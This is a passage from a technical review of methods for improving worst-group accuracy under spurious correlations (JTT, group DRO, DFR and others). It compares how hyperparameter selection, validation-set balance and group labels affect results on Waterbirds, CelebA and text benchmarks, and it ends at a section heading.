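### Selecting by average accuracy

Liu and colleagues ran this experiment on the three methods in their paper that use no group labels on the training set. They tuned each method once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy, both on the validation set. The table shows the selected models' worst-group accuracy on the test set.

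| Method | Waterbirds: tuned for average | Waterbirds: tuned for worst group | CelebA: tuned for average | CelebA: tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, and Learning from Failure loses 34 and 53. All six scores in the "average" columns are below ERM's 72.6% and 47.2% from the same paper, but the comparison is uneven because Liu and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy.

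JTT's losses are easy to explain. Its best model for the worst group is four to eight points behind ERM in average accuracy. Some JTT settings produce a model that behaves much like an ERM model, and selecting by average accuracy tends to favor those settings. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to a weaker L2 penalty and more epochs of training, the conditions in which a network memorizes its rare examples.

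Even these results start from a favorable set of candidate hyperparameters. On Waterbirds, JTT does well when its first stage lasts between 40 and 60 epochs and worse when it is much shorter or longer. Liu and colleagues searched only 40, 50 and 60 epochs. Someone applying JTT to a new dataset without group labels would have to find that range first.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, describe a further problem with deciding when to stop training. They tracked a ResNet-34, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, as it trained on Waterbirds. For part of the run, its accuracy kept rising on birds with mismatched backgrounds but temporarily fell on birds with matching ones. Birds with matching backgrounds account for most of the average, so average accuracy fell too. Early stopping at the peak of average accuracy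 can therefore end a run while the network is still improving on the rare groups.

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison for seven methods, including group DRO, which uses group labels in training. They tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method and dataset. Four of the methods balance the data across classes or groups. Reweighting draws examples from each class or group with equal probability, and subsampling discards examples until all classes or groups are the same size. The figures below are averages over Waterbirds, CelebA and the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

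| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Loss | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 15.6 | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 19.7 | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 13.1 | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 17.2 | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 10.4 | 68.4% |
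| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 14.9 | 65.6% |

An ERM model selected by worst-group accuracy (73.5%) does better than any method selected by average accuracy, including the three that had a group label for every training example. When selection uses group labels, also using them in training adds only 4.3 points, the difference between group DRO and class reweighting. These figures support Idrissi and colleagues' conclusion that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

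The selection criterion also changes the ranking of the methods. JTT is slightly ahead of ERM under worst-group selection but 3.5 points behind it under average selection, where group subsampling also overtakes group DRO. Group subsampling probably loses the least because its training set is already balanced, so even a poorly chosen model is fairly good. It also tolerates weak regularization, which tuning for average accuracy tends to favor. When Idrissi and colleagues restricted the choice to weakly regularized models, group subsampling lost 1.5 points and the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12.

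### The mix of images in the validation set

On Waterbirds, "average accuracy" can mean a plain average over the background-balanced validation images or an average weighted by the training set's mix of groups, and the choice can change which model is selected. The ERM and JTT models of Liu and colleagues show this if their test accuracies stand in for validation accuracies. Weighted by the training set's mix of groups, ERM leads JTT by 97.3% to 93.3%. In the plain average, ERM scores about 86% and JTT scores at least 86.7%, which is its accuracy on its worst group. A researcher who uses the plain average would pick JTT without looking at group labels, although someone had already used those labels to build the balanced validation set.

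Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues weight each Waterbirds validation image so that the groups count in their training proportions. They argue that without this weighting, the validation split would give some group information to a method that is supposed to work without it. CelebA's skewed validation set doesn't need this correction, and JTT does worse than ERM there on either kind of average.

This may be one reason why all three methods in Liu and colleagues' experiment lost more on CelebA than on Waterbirds when tuned for average accuracy. But the two datasets differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't confirm this. A cleaner test would change only the Waterbirds validation set, giving it the training set's 95/5 split.

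### The "price of unawareness"

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a score for how much a method depends on group labels for selection. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of hyperparameter combinations a researcher tries, and let $\gamma^*$ be the one with the highest average accuracy on the validation set. The *price of unawareness* is

$$\text{PoU}=\frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\text{WGA}_{\text{test}}(\gamma)}{\text{WGA}_{\text{test}}(\gamma^*)}$$

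where WGA is worst-group accuracy. A price of 1 means that selecting by average accuracy found the best candidate for the worst group. A price of 1.5 means that the best candidate was one and a half times as accurate on its worst group as the one selected.

They measured the accuracy lost through hyperparameter selection for ERM and three methods that train without group labels: Learning from Failure, JTT and MaskTune. They also reported the mean worst-group accuracy over all candidates, which is the expected result of picking one at random. The networks were ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet, and the CelebA models were trained on only 15% of the training set.

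| Method | Waterbirds: selected by average | Waterbirds: mean of candidates | Waterbirds: price | CelebA: selected by average | CelebA: mean of candidates | CelebA: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 27.2% | 1.03 | 34.8% | 24.5% | 1.01 |
| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 51.7% | 1.32 | 40.0% | 45.6% | 1.68 |
| JTT | 44.5% | 49.6% | 1.36 | 37.8% | 41.1% | 1.25 |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 1.53 | 37.0% | 29.9% | 1.07 |

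For JTT and Learning from Failure, selecting hyperparameters by average accuracy did worse than picking them at random on both datasets, although the difference for Learning from Failure on Waterbirds is tiny. MaskTune lost 11 points on Waterbirds when selected this way. Average accuracy was a useful guide for ERM. This contrast makes sense if most bad ERM candidates are just badly trained, while a debiasing method with high average accuracy often hasn't debiased the model at all.

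The ratio has to be read together with the accuracy. ERM's ratio is almost as low as possible because none of its candidates does well on the worst group. The numerator is the best *test* score among the candidates, so chance alone can push the ratio above 1, and a longer list of candidates will tend to raise it.

The list of candidate hyperparameters also limited how well JTT could do. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues fixed the learning rate and L2 penalty of every other method at the values they had selected for ERM, whereas Liu and colleagues had needed an L2 penalty 10,000 times as large for JTT as for ERM on Waterbirds. Without that larger penalty, even JTT's best candidate reached only about 60% worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.7% in the original paper. The same ratio computed from Liu and colleagues' results, with their worst-group-tuned model in the numerator, is 1.39 for JTT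 on Waterbirds and 2.00 on CelebA. The CelebA ratio of 1.25 is therefore probably too low for a fully tuned JTT.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own method, TAB (Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation), adds no hyperparameters, so it needs no search and its price is 1. It trains a helper network and records the loss of every training image throughout the run. It then splits each class into two clusters of images with similar loss histories, repeats images from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, and trains a new network on the rebalanced data. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA. These scores are 11 and 5 points above ERM's under the same conditions, but far below what the methods in the previous tables reach with group labels for selection. Group DRO, the only method in this comparison with access to group labels, scored 68.5% and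 85.7%.

### Noise in small validation groups

Group labels on the validation set help only if the set contains enough rare images. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the group has $n$ validation images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 2.6 points for $p=0.9$ and $n=133$. Two candidates whose true accuracies differ by one point are hard to tell apart on so few images.

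Choosing the candidate with the highest validation score makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 90% on the smallest group and make their errors independently. The highest of their 50 validation scores will be around 95%. Real candidates share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller in practice, but there are also more of them, because every epoch at which training could stop is another candidate. Idrissi and colleagues ran each hyperparameter combination five times. Averaging over runs reduces the noise from training, but not the noise from having few validation images, because every run is scored on the same images.

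To test how small the validation set can get, Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for worst-group accuracy on the full set, then on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of it. The group sizes in the table assume that each reduced set keeps the original group proportions, and the standard errors assume a true accuracy of 90%.

| Share of validation set kept | Waterbirds on land | Standard error | JTT on Waterbirds | Blond men | Standard error | JTT on CelebA |
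|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 2.6 | 86.7% | 182 | 2.2 | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | about 27 | 5.8 | 84.0% | about 36 | 5.0 | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | about 13 | 8.3 | 86.9% | about 18 | 7.1 | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | about 7 | 11.3 | 76.0% | about 9 | 10.0 | 82.2% |

JTT's score on Waterbirds stays high with as little as a tenth of the validation set, then drops by almost 11 points with less. In the caption for these results, Liu and colleagues report the drop on CelebA, but their numbers show it on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the score is the same at three of the four validation set sizes, presumably because each led to the same model.

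With seven images, measured accuracy moves in steps of 14 points. A model that correctly classifies 70% of waterbirds on land has an 8% chance of getting all seven right. Among 50 such models with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly get a perfect score and beat a model with a true accuracy of 90% that missed one bird.

The CelebA result holds with about nine blond men, which suggests that the number of images isn't all that matters. A rough measurement is enough to separate good candidates from much worse ones, and confusing the good ones with each other does little harm if they are about equal. Methods differ in how close their best settings are. Across the five best settings that Idrissi and colleagues found for each method on CelebA, test worst-group accuracy varied by 0.8 points for group DRO and 5.8 points for JTT.

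### Two rare images in the validation set

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender argue that earlier evaluations made tuning artificially easy by including plenty of images from rare groups in the validation set. They cut several datasets, including the CelebA hair-color task but not Waterbirds, to 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images for each rare group. They kept the test sets large.

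They selected most models by *average group accuracy*, the mean accuracy across the four groups. With two images in a group, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one of those images can change the average by 12.5 points.

The clearest evidence comes from P-ClArC, which estimates the direction in a network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes it. Users must choose the layer at which to do so. Delzer and Bender tested it on a version of the hair-color task where blond men were the only rare group. Average group accuracy on the validation set was highest when they removed the direction after the first layer, but on the test set it was highest after the sixth. They therefore selected an inferior model even though the same search had produced a better one.

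Selection still worked on Squares, a synthetic dataset in which the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background is the attribute. Validation and test accuracy peaked at the same layer. Two images are apparently enough to represent a group whose members look much alike, but not a group as varied as the blond men in CelebA.

The methods also differed in how many settings there were to search. P-ClArC has 13 possible layers, two choices of class, two ways of computing the direction and three ways of summarizing the features, which makes 156 combinations, not counting the choice of when to stop training. For group DRO, Delzer and Bender tuned only the strength of the L2 penalty, trying five values. They think this helped group DRO produce more consistent results, because a small search is less likely to turn up a biased model that happens to get both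 rare images right.

The study is weaker evidence about how well the methods themselves work. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the two versions of the hair-color task by only 1.2 and 2.4 points, but it had eight training images of each rare group, and Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already fitted those images. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they did not vary the size of the validation set on its own. The study is also an extreme case, since even the standard CelebA validation set has 182 blond men.

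### Equal access and the cost of labels

Liu and colleagues tuned ERM, CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure and JTT on the same validation images with the same group labels. JTT's 14-point lead over ERM on Waterbirds therefore does not come from better information, and the ranking is fair for someone who has such labels.

A ranking of methods tuned with group labels doesn't carry over to someone who tunes without them, because the labels help some methods more than others. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiment, the benefit ranged from 10.4 to 24.4 points, a wide enough spread to reverse the order of JTT and ERM.

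Liu and colleagues also point out that a small labeled set takes little work to make. JTT kept its accuracy with 119 validation images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA, and one person could label that many by hand in an afternoon. This is a good argument when the user already knows which attribute to label. They concede that the user must know about the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly, which may be difficult in real applications.

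The number 119 also understates how much labeling a user might need, since it counts images from a validation set that Sagawa and colleagues had enriched with rare combinations. About 13 of the 119 are waterbirds on land. Such birds make up only 1.2% of the training set, so a user would have to look through some 1,100 images with the training set's proportions to find 13. That is still practical for pictures of birds, but would be less so for medical scans that only a specialist can label.

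### Selecting by the worst class

Class labels come with every dataset, and they may be enough to choose hyperparameters. In *Change is Hard*, the paper that introduced SubpopBench, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested selection by *worst-class accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any class. They trained models with a wide range of methods and used several scores to decide when to stop training. For each score, they measured the loss in worst-group test accuracy relative to an oracle that always stops at the best point. Their main comparison covers six datasets, including CelebA but not Waterbirds.

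| Score used for stopping | Loss on CelebA | Average loss on six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean over classes) | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Worst-class F1 score | 13.4 | 5.1 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 15.0 |

Choosing hyperparameters by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy loses 1.8 points on average, and choosing them by overall accuracy loses 15.0. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues found that selecting by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy lost less than two points on average. They conclude that the validation set may not need group labels if the selection score is good.

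This is the strongest result against the view that selecting hyperparameters requires group labels. It also means that part of the large losses in the earlier experiments was avoidable. Those losses came from selecting by *average* accuracy, and users would have had class labels to select with instead.

The loss is larger on CelebA than on any of the other five datasets, perhaps because men make up only 6% of the blond people in the validation set. If accuracy on blond men falls from 90% to 40%, accuracy on the blond class falls by three points, and a rise of about three points in accuracy on blond women would hide it. Worst-class accuracy probably works as well as it does on CelebA because accuracy on the two groups tends to rise and fall together, since a model that predicts "blond" more often classifies more of both groups correctly.

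On Waterbirds, the same 50-point fall in accuracy for waterbirds on land would lower accuracy for the whole waterbird class by 25 points, because half of the validation waterbirds are on land. If the validation set had the training set's proportions, class accuracy would fall by only 2.5 points. Good results from worst-class selection on Waterbirds would therefore depend on the balanced validation split, as they do for selection by average accuracy.

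The averages also hide differences between methods. When Yang and colleagues chose hyperparameters by worst-class accuracy, without any group labels, JTT scored 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, which is 15 and 33 points below the figures in the original paper. They searched different hyperparameter ranges than the original paper did, so the selection method may not explain the whole gap.

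### Inferring the missing groups

Some researchers try to reconstruct the group labels instead. XRM guesses the groups in both the training and validation sets from the prediction errors of trained models, so a user can then select hyperparameters by performance on the worst guessed group. Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* that this approach assumes models make errors because they have learned the spurious correlation. When they have not learned it, the guessed groups can do harm.

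Arefin and colleagues' method, CoBalT, finds recurring visual concepts, such as trees or water, and balances the classes within each concept during training. One hyperparameter controls how strongly it favors rare combinations. They suggest setting this hyperparameter by the silhouette score, which measures how clearly clusters are separated and requires no group labels. But they too cite Idrissi and colleagues' finding that group information is crucial for selecting models. They also note that SPARE, another method that infers groups, needs group labels on validation data to choose the epoch at which it infers the groups.

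Delzer and Bender's experiments show how guessed groups can mislead hyperparameter selection. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, and drew the groups by hand from plots of the clusters. They got no usable groups on the hair-color task because the clusters often followed the color of the background instead of gender. They did get groups on a task where the label was whether a person smiles and the attribute was the opacity of an added watermark, but only 20% of the images assigned to one of the two rare groups belonged there.

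They then tuned RR-ClArC, which penalizes a network's sensitivity to the spurious attribute, on the smiling task. The model they selected with true group labels had an average group accuracy of 68.7% on the test set, and the one they selected with guessed labels had 57.0%. The 20 best candidates from the search with guessed labels included a model that would have done about as well as the best model trained with true labels, but they passed it over because the validation set had the same poor labels.

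The same study also tested CFKD (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation), which replaces group labels with a teacher. The method alters images until the classifier changes its answer, and the teacher judges whether the correct answer has also changed. Delzer and Bender selected models by how often the teacher and classifier agreed. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on both versions of the hair-color task, at 79.1% and 87.2%, though this may be due more to the altered images it adds to the training set than to the selection score. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on group-balanced data, so CFKD still used group information indirectly. In practice, a human expert would have to replace this network.

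Most of the recent methods that report scores on Waterbirds and CelebA still use group labels in training or model selection. SCER and POTER use them in training, and D2CP uses them to select the final model, as Liu and colleagues did for JTT in 2021. A user without group labels would have to select a D2CP model by some other score, and couldn't tell from the published results how well it would perform.

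## Repeat trials against simple data balancing

For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reran a range of methods for training a model on images from several sources, such as photographs and cartoons, so that it can classify images from a source it has never seen. They tuned every method under the same conditions and found that well-tuned ERM was competitive with the specialized methods. Earlier papers had apparently compared their methods with weak baselines.

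This result may not carry over to Waterbirds and CelebA, where every group in the test set also occurs in training. Idrissi, Lopez-Paz and two colleagues ran a similar comparison for worst-group accuracy. They had noticed that class sizes are very unequal in three of the four popular benchmarks and group sizes in all four, so they asked whether balancing the data would work as well as group DRO or JTT.

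### Group DRO against equal groups

For each of their seven methods, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 hyperparameter combinations and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table shows the worst-group test accuracy of the chosen combinations, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
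|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
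| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

Group subsampling beat group DRO by 2.0 points on Waterbirds and lost to it by 1.3 on CelebA. Neither difference is large compared with the variation between runs. Idrissi and colleagues tested whether mean scores differed among the three methods that use group labels in training, and found a significant difference only on MultiNLI. With five runs per method, such a test can miss a moderate difference.

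Class subsampling on MultiNLI is nearly the same as ERM, because the three classes are almost equal in size and the method discards only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs. It still scored 2.7 points below ERM. This suggests that noise alone can produce gaps of two or three points, so a lead of that size between other methods in the table is weak evidence that one is better.

Group subsampling performs well with very little data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so the method trains on 4 × 56 = 224 images and discards the other 95%. On CelebA it keeps 5,548 of 162,770 images. An epoch took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. However, on Waterbirds the best subsampling run needed 175 epochs, while the best group DRO run needed only six. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods don't make good use of the data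 they keep.

In the table, Group DRO leads ERM by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA, whereas Sagawa and colleagues reported leads of 27.7 and 41.1 in 2019. Most of the difference comes from ERM, which scored 21.8 and 31.9 points higher than in 2019. Group DRO scored 4.3 and 2.0 points lower. Idrissi and colleagues' list of tuned settings doesn't include the extra term for small groups, which could account for Group DRO's lower score on Waterbirds.

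It is not clear why ERM did so well on CelebA. The five best ERM runs all used an L2 penalty of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, the largest in the search. But a strong penalty can't be the whole explanation, because ERM scored only 37.8% when Sagawa and colleagues tried one. The search also covered more learning rates and batch sizes than a typical baseline gets, and allowed a choice of 60 stopping points. Liu and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues both got about 47% with ERM, and SubpopBench reports around 60%. It would be good to reproduce the outlying 79.7% result before treating CelebA as nearly solved by tuning.

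### The exception on MultiNLI

On MultiNLI, group DRO beat the second-best method, group reweighting, by 8.4 points. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a model can't get far by relying on negation alone and has to learn other features. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest, 1,521 pairs, discards 96% of the data to remove a cue that affects few pairs.

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too blunt for such a mild correlation, and that group DRO can correct for it with less damage because it adjusts its weights to the current losses. Their only direct evidence is one sentence pair, which they call cherry-picked. The lead itself is solid, and has held up in repeat trials better than any other claimed advantage of group DRO over simple balancing. Sagawa and colleagues had found a lead of 12.9 points over equal sampling. Yang and colleagues,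 who gave every method group labels for this comparison, later got 76.0% for group DRO and 72.3% for resampling.

### JTT's lead over ERM in three studies

JTT has fared worse. Yang and colleagues reported its SubpopBench scores for models selected using group labels and for models selected by worst-class accuracy.

| Study | Group labels for selection | Waterbirds: ERM → JTT | Gain | CelebA: ERM → JTT | Gain |
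|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | 72.6% → 86.7% | +14.1 | 47.2% → 81.1% | +33.9 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Yes | 85.5% → 85.6% | +0.1 | 79.7% → 75.6% | −4.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | 69.1% → 71.0% | +1.9 | 57.6% → 66.0% | +8.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | No | 69.1% → 71.2% | +2.1 | 57.6% → 48.3% | −9.3 |

The last row is the hardest test for JTT, but it isn't a repeat of the original experiment, since Liu and colleagues selected their models with group labels. The two middle rows are the fair comparison. On Waterbirds, JTT gains at most two points in both. On CelebA, the two differences have opposite signs, but each is only about one standard error from zero, because JTT's standard deviation was 7.7 points over five runs in one study and 11.9 over three runs in the other.

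The gain shrank for different reasons in the two studies, which becomes clear when the change in each method's score is listed separately.

| Change from Liu and colleagues' scores (with group labels for selection) | ERM | JTT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues | +12.9 | −1.1 | −14.0 |
| CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues | +32.5 | −5.5 | −38.0 |
| Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues | −3.5 | −15.7 | −12.2 |
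| CelebA, Yang and colleagues | +10.4 | −15.1 | −25.5 |

In Idrissi and colleagues' study, JTT did nearly as well on Waterbirds as originally reported, but its gain over ERM vanished because ERM caught up. ERM's improvement accounts for about 90% of the change in that gain on both Waterbirds and CelebA. In SubpopBench, ERM did slightly worse on Waterbirds, so the change there comes entirely from JTT scoring below its published result. On CelebA, ERM's improvement accounts for about 40% of the change, and JTT's lower score accounts for the rest.

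SubpopBench probably didn't test JTT with the settings it needs. Yang and colleagues drew 16 random combinations of settings per method, but they don't list the L2 penalty among the settings they searched, and Liu and colleagues had set it very high for JTT on Waterbirds. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues ran the first stage for 20% to 80% of 30,000 steps, with at least 64 images per step. The first stage therefore always lasted more than two epochs, compared with one in the original paper, so more of the rare images may have dropped out of the error set.

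Defenders of JTT can also object that Idrissi and colleagues' protocol searches JTT's hyperparameters less thoroughly than ERM's, even though its ranges include Liu and colleagues' choices for the first stage and the upweighting factor. Leaving aside the stopping point, the grid has 105 combinations for ERM. JTT has two more hyperparameters, which brings its grid on Waterbirds to 1,890. Fifty draws can cover almost half of ERM's grid but less than 3% of JTT's. This is a handicap if the aim is to find out how good JTT can be. However, anyone choosing a method for a new dataset faces the same handicap, because the extra settings take them just as much computation to search.

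In Idrissi and colleagues' study, class reweighting roughly matched or beat JTT on all four datasets, with no extra hyperparameters to tune. SubpopBench's results are similar for CelebA. When models were selected using validation group labels, resampling by class reached 82.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 16 points above JTT and 25 above ERM. On Waterbirds, it reached only 70.0%, within a point of both. JTT's error set indirectly gives the rarer class more weight, and on CelebA that seems to be most of what a method needs to do.

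### Explaining last-layer retraining

DFR's results have held up better. DFR is a form of *last-layer retraining*, which means refitting a trained network's last layer on held-out data. DFR requires the groups in that data to be the same size.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reported that equal groups weren't necessary to improve worst-group accuracy. Refitting the last layer on a held-out part of the training data gave substantially better worst-group accuracy than ERM, without group labels or additional images. The paper called this a "free lunch". It also proposed SELF, which refits the layer on held-out images that the model misclassifies or on which two models disagree. SELF came close to DFR on four benchmarks while using less than 3% of the held-out class labels.

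The free lunch was puzzling because a random part of the training data has the same skew as the rest. LaBonte and Muthukumar returned to the puzzle with two other researchers in the 2025 paper by Hill and colleagues. Their initial hypothesis involved *neural collapse*, a tendency of long-trained networks to give all the training images of a class nearly the same features. The common groups would determine those features, so the last layer would suit only these groups. The features of held-out images would not have collapsed, so a last layer fitted to them might draw a fairer boundary.

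To test this, Hill and colleagues measured the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between classes:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure goes to zero as the features collapse. It stayed well above zero on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training, and was roughly the same on training and held-out images. Hill and colleagues gave up the hypothesis and reported the failure.

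They then varied the group balance of the training set and the held-out set separately, making the smaller group in each class between 5% and 100% of the size of the larger one while keeping the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out images to ERM's training data. Retraining the last layer helped significantly only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced.

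This pattern is better evidence than the correlations that Hill and colleagues emphasize. They report an average correlation above 0.9 between the scores of ERM and last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but they calculated each coefficient from only five group ratios. One of the CelebA coefficients is 0.35.

The result also held when Hill and colleagues used the datasets' ordinary proportions and no class balancing. Last-layer retraining was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets.

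They attribute the "free lunch" reported in 2023 to two features of the earlier experiments. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM models had trained on class-balanced batches with many repeated images, which lowers worst-group accuracy on those datasets and so left a lot of room for the new last layer to improve it. On Waterbirds, the held-out data was half of the official validation set, which is much more balanced than the training set.

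AFR, which also fits a new last layer without group labels, balances the groups indirectly. It gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y}\exp(-\gamma\hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the ERM model assigned to the correct class, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out images in that class, and $\gamma$ is a setting to tune. With $\gamma=4$, an image with $\hat p=0.1$ gets about 25 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p=0.9$. Images with a low $\hat p$ come disproportionately from the rare groups. With $\gamma=0$, only the class balancing remains.

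Hill and colleagues still recommend last-layer retraining because it requires balancing only a small held-out set. It can also repair a network trained with poor class balancing. On CelebA, giving the rarer class more weight in the loss made ERM perform very poorly, but refitting the last layer on class-balanced data matched the best class-balanced ERM model.

### DFR and the even split in Waterbirds

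If balance is what matters, the Waterbirds validation set should give DFR an advantage that it lacks on CelebA. Yang and colleagues say their DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced validation set. Without group labels, SubpopBench's group-based methods use classes instead, so DFR presumably balances only the classes in that case.

On Waterbirds this makes almost no difference, because the validation split is even, so balancing the classes nearly balances the groups too. On CelebA, men make up 6% of the blond people in the validation set and 49% of the others, and balancing the classes doesn't change that difference. Without group labels, DFR should therefore lose little on Waterbirds and a lot on CelebA, as SubpopBench's scores show.

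| Group labels available | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: DFR | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 69.1% | 91.0% | 62.6% | 90.4% |
| Validation only | 69.1% | 89.0% | 57.6% | 86.3% |
| None | 69.1% | 89.0% | 57.6% | 73.7% |

Removing the validation group labels does not lower DFR's score on Waterbirds, but lowers it by 12.6 points on CelebA. In the last row, DFR is 11.5 points ahead of the next-best method on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it is slightly behind plain resampling by class, which scored 74.1%. DFR's lead on Waterbirds without group labels thus depends on a validation set that Sagawa and colleagues had already balanced by hand. A user who set aside a random part of a skewed dataset for validation would have a skewed validation set, as in CelebA.

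New images also help, so the split doesn't explain everything. SubpopBench includes classifier retraining, which refits the last layer on balanced draws from the *training* images. With group labels, it reached 79.7% on Waterbirds, about halfway between ERM's 69.1% and DFR's 91.0%. New images without better balance gave no improvement in Hill and colleagues' experiments, so DFR seems to need both. How much the new images add is uncertain. SubpopBench shows an 11-point gap on Waterbirds, but outside that benchmark, the DFR variant that uses training images scores 90.2%, only about three points below DFR with new images.

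### Wrong group labels

All of these comparisons assume the group labels are correct. This is nearly true for Waterbirds backgrounds, since Sagawa and colleagues chose them. Labels for a real dataset would come from annotators or from a model that predicts them, as in D2CP. Yang and colleagues list mislabeled attributes among the complications that SubpopBench leaves out.

Label errors could matter a great deal. Suppose that a random 5% of the background labels in the Waterbirds training set are wrong. The group labeled "waterbird on land" would then contain about 53 birds on land and 53 on water, because the training set has 19 times as many waterbirds on water as on land. About half of the group labeled "landbird on water" would also be mislabeled. Balancing the labeled groups would lower the share of birds on matching backgrounds from 95% to about 75%, instead of the intended 50%. With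 the same error rate in CelebA's gender labels, about 46% of the people labeled as blond men would be women.

The same error rate would hardly affect the Waterbirds validation set, where the two groups of waterbirds are equally large and only 5% of each labeled group would be wrong. On CelebA, about 45% of the images labeled as blond men would show women. An experiment on label noise that used only Waterbirds could therefore easily overstate DFR's resistance to wrong labels.

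### Limits of rerunning the same datasets

The repeat trials changed the baselines, the hyperparameter search and the random seeds, but not the images. The standard deviations in Idrissi and colleagues' table come from reshuffling the data and reinitializing the last layer, and every CelebA run uses the same 180 blond men in the test set. The ± 1.1 beside group DRO's score therefore understates the uncertainty about how well the method would do on a new sample of portraits. Rerunning the trials also doesn't correct errors in the images or labels.

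The near tie between group DRO and balancing on Waterbirds may mean that balancing is as good as group DRO in general, or that Waterbirds is too easy to separate the two methods. The second explanation is plausible because a pretrained network can learn the task from 224 images. The MultiNLI result supports it too, but MultiNLI is a single text dataset with an unusually rare cue. Idrissi and colleagues end by asking whether these benchmarks represent a real problem and, if so, whether any method can still beat simple balancing on them. More runs on the same four datasets could answer only the second question.

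## The same methods compared across many datasets

To test whether a method that wins on Waterbirds and CelebA also wins elsewhere, researchers have to tune the same methods in the same way on many datasets. Yang and colleagues released a broad comparison of this kind, SubpopBench, in 2023. It shows large gains on some datasets and none on others. Bell and colleagues later used its scores to argue that the best methods differ from one spurious-correlation benchmark to another.

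### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

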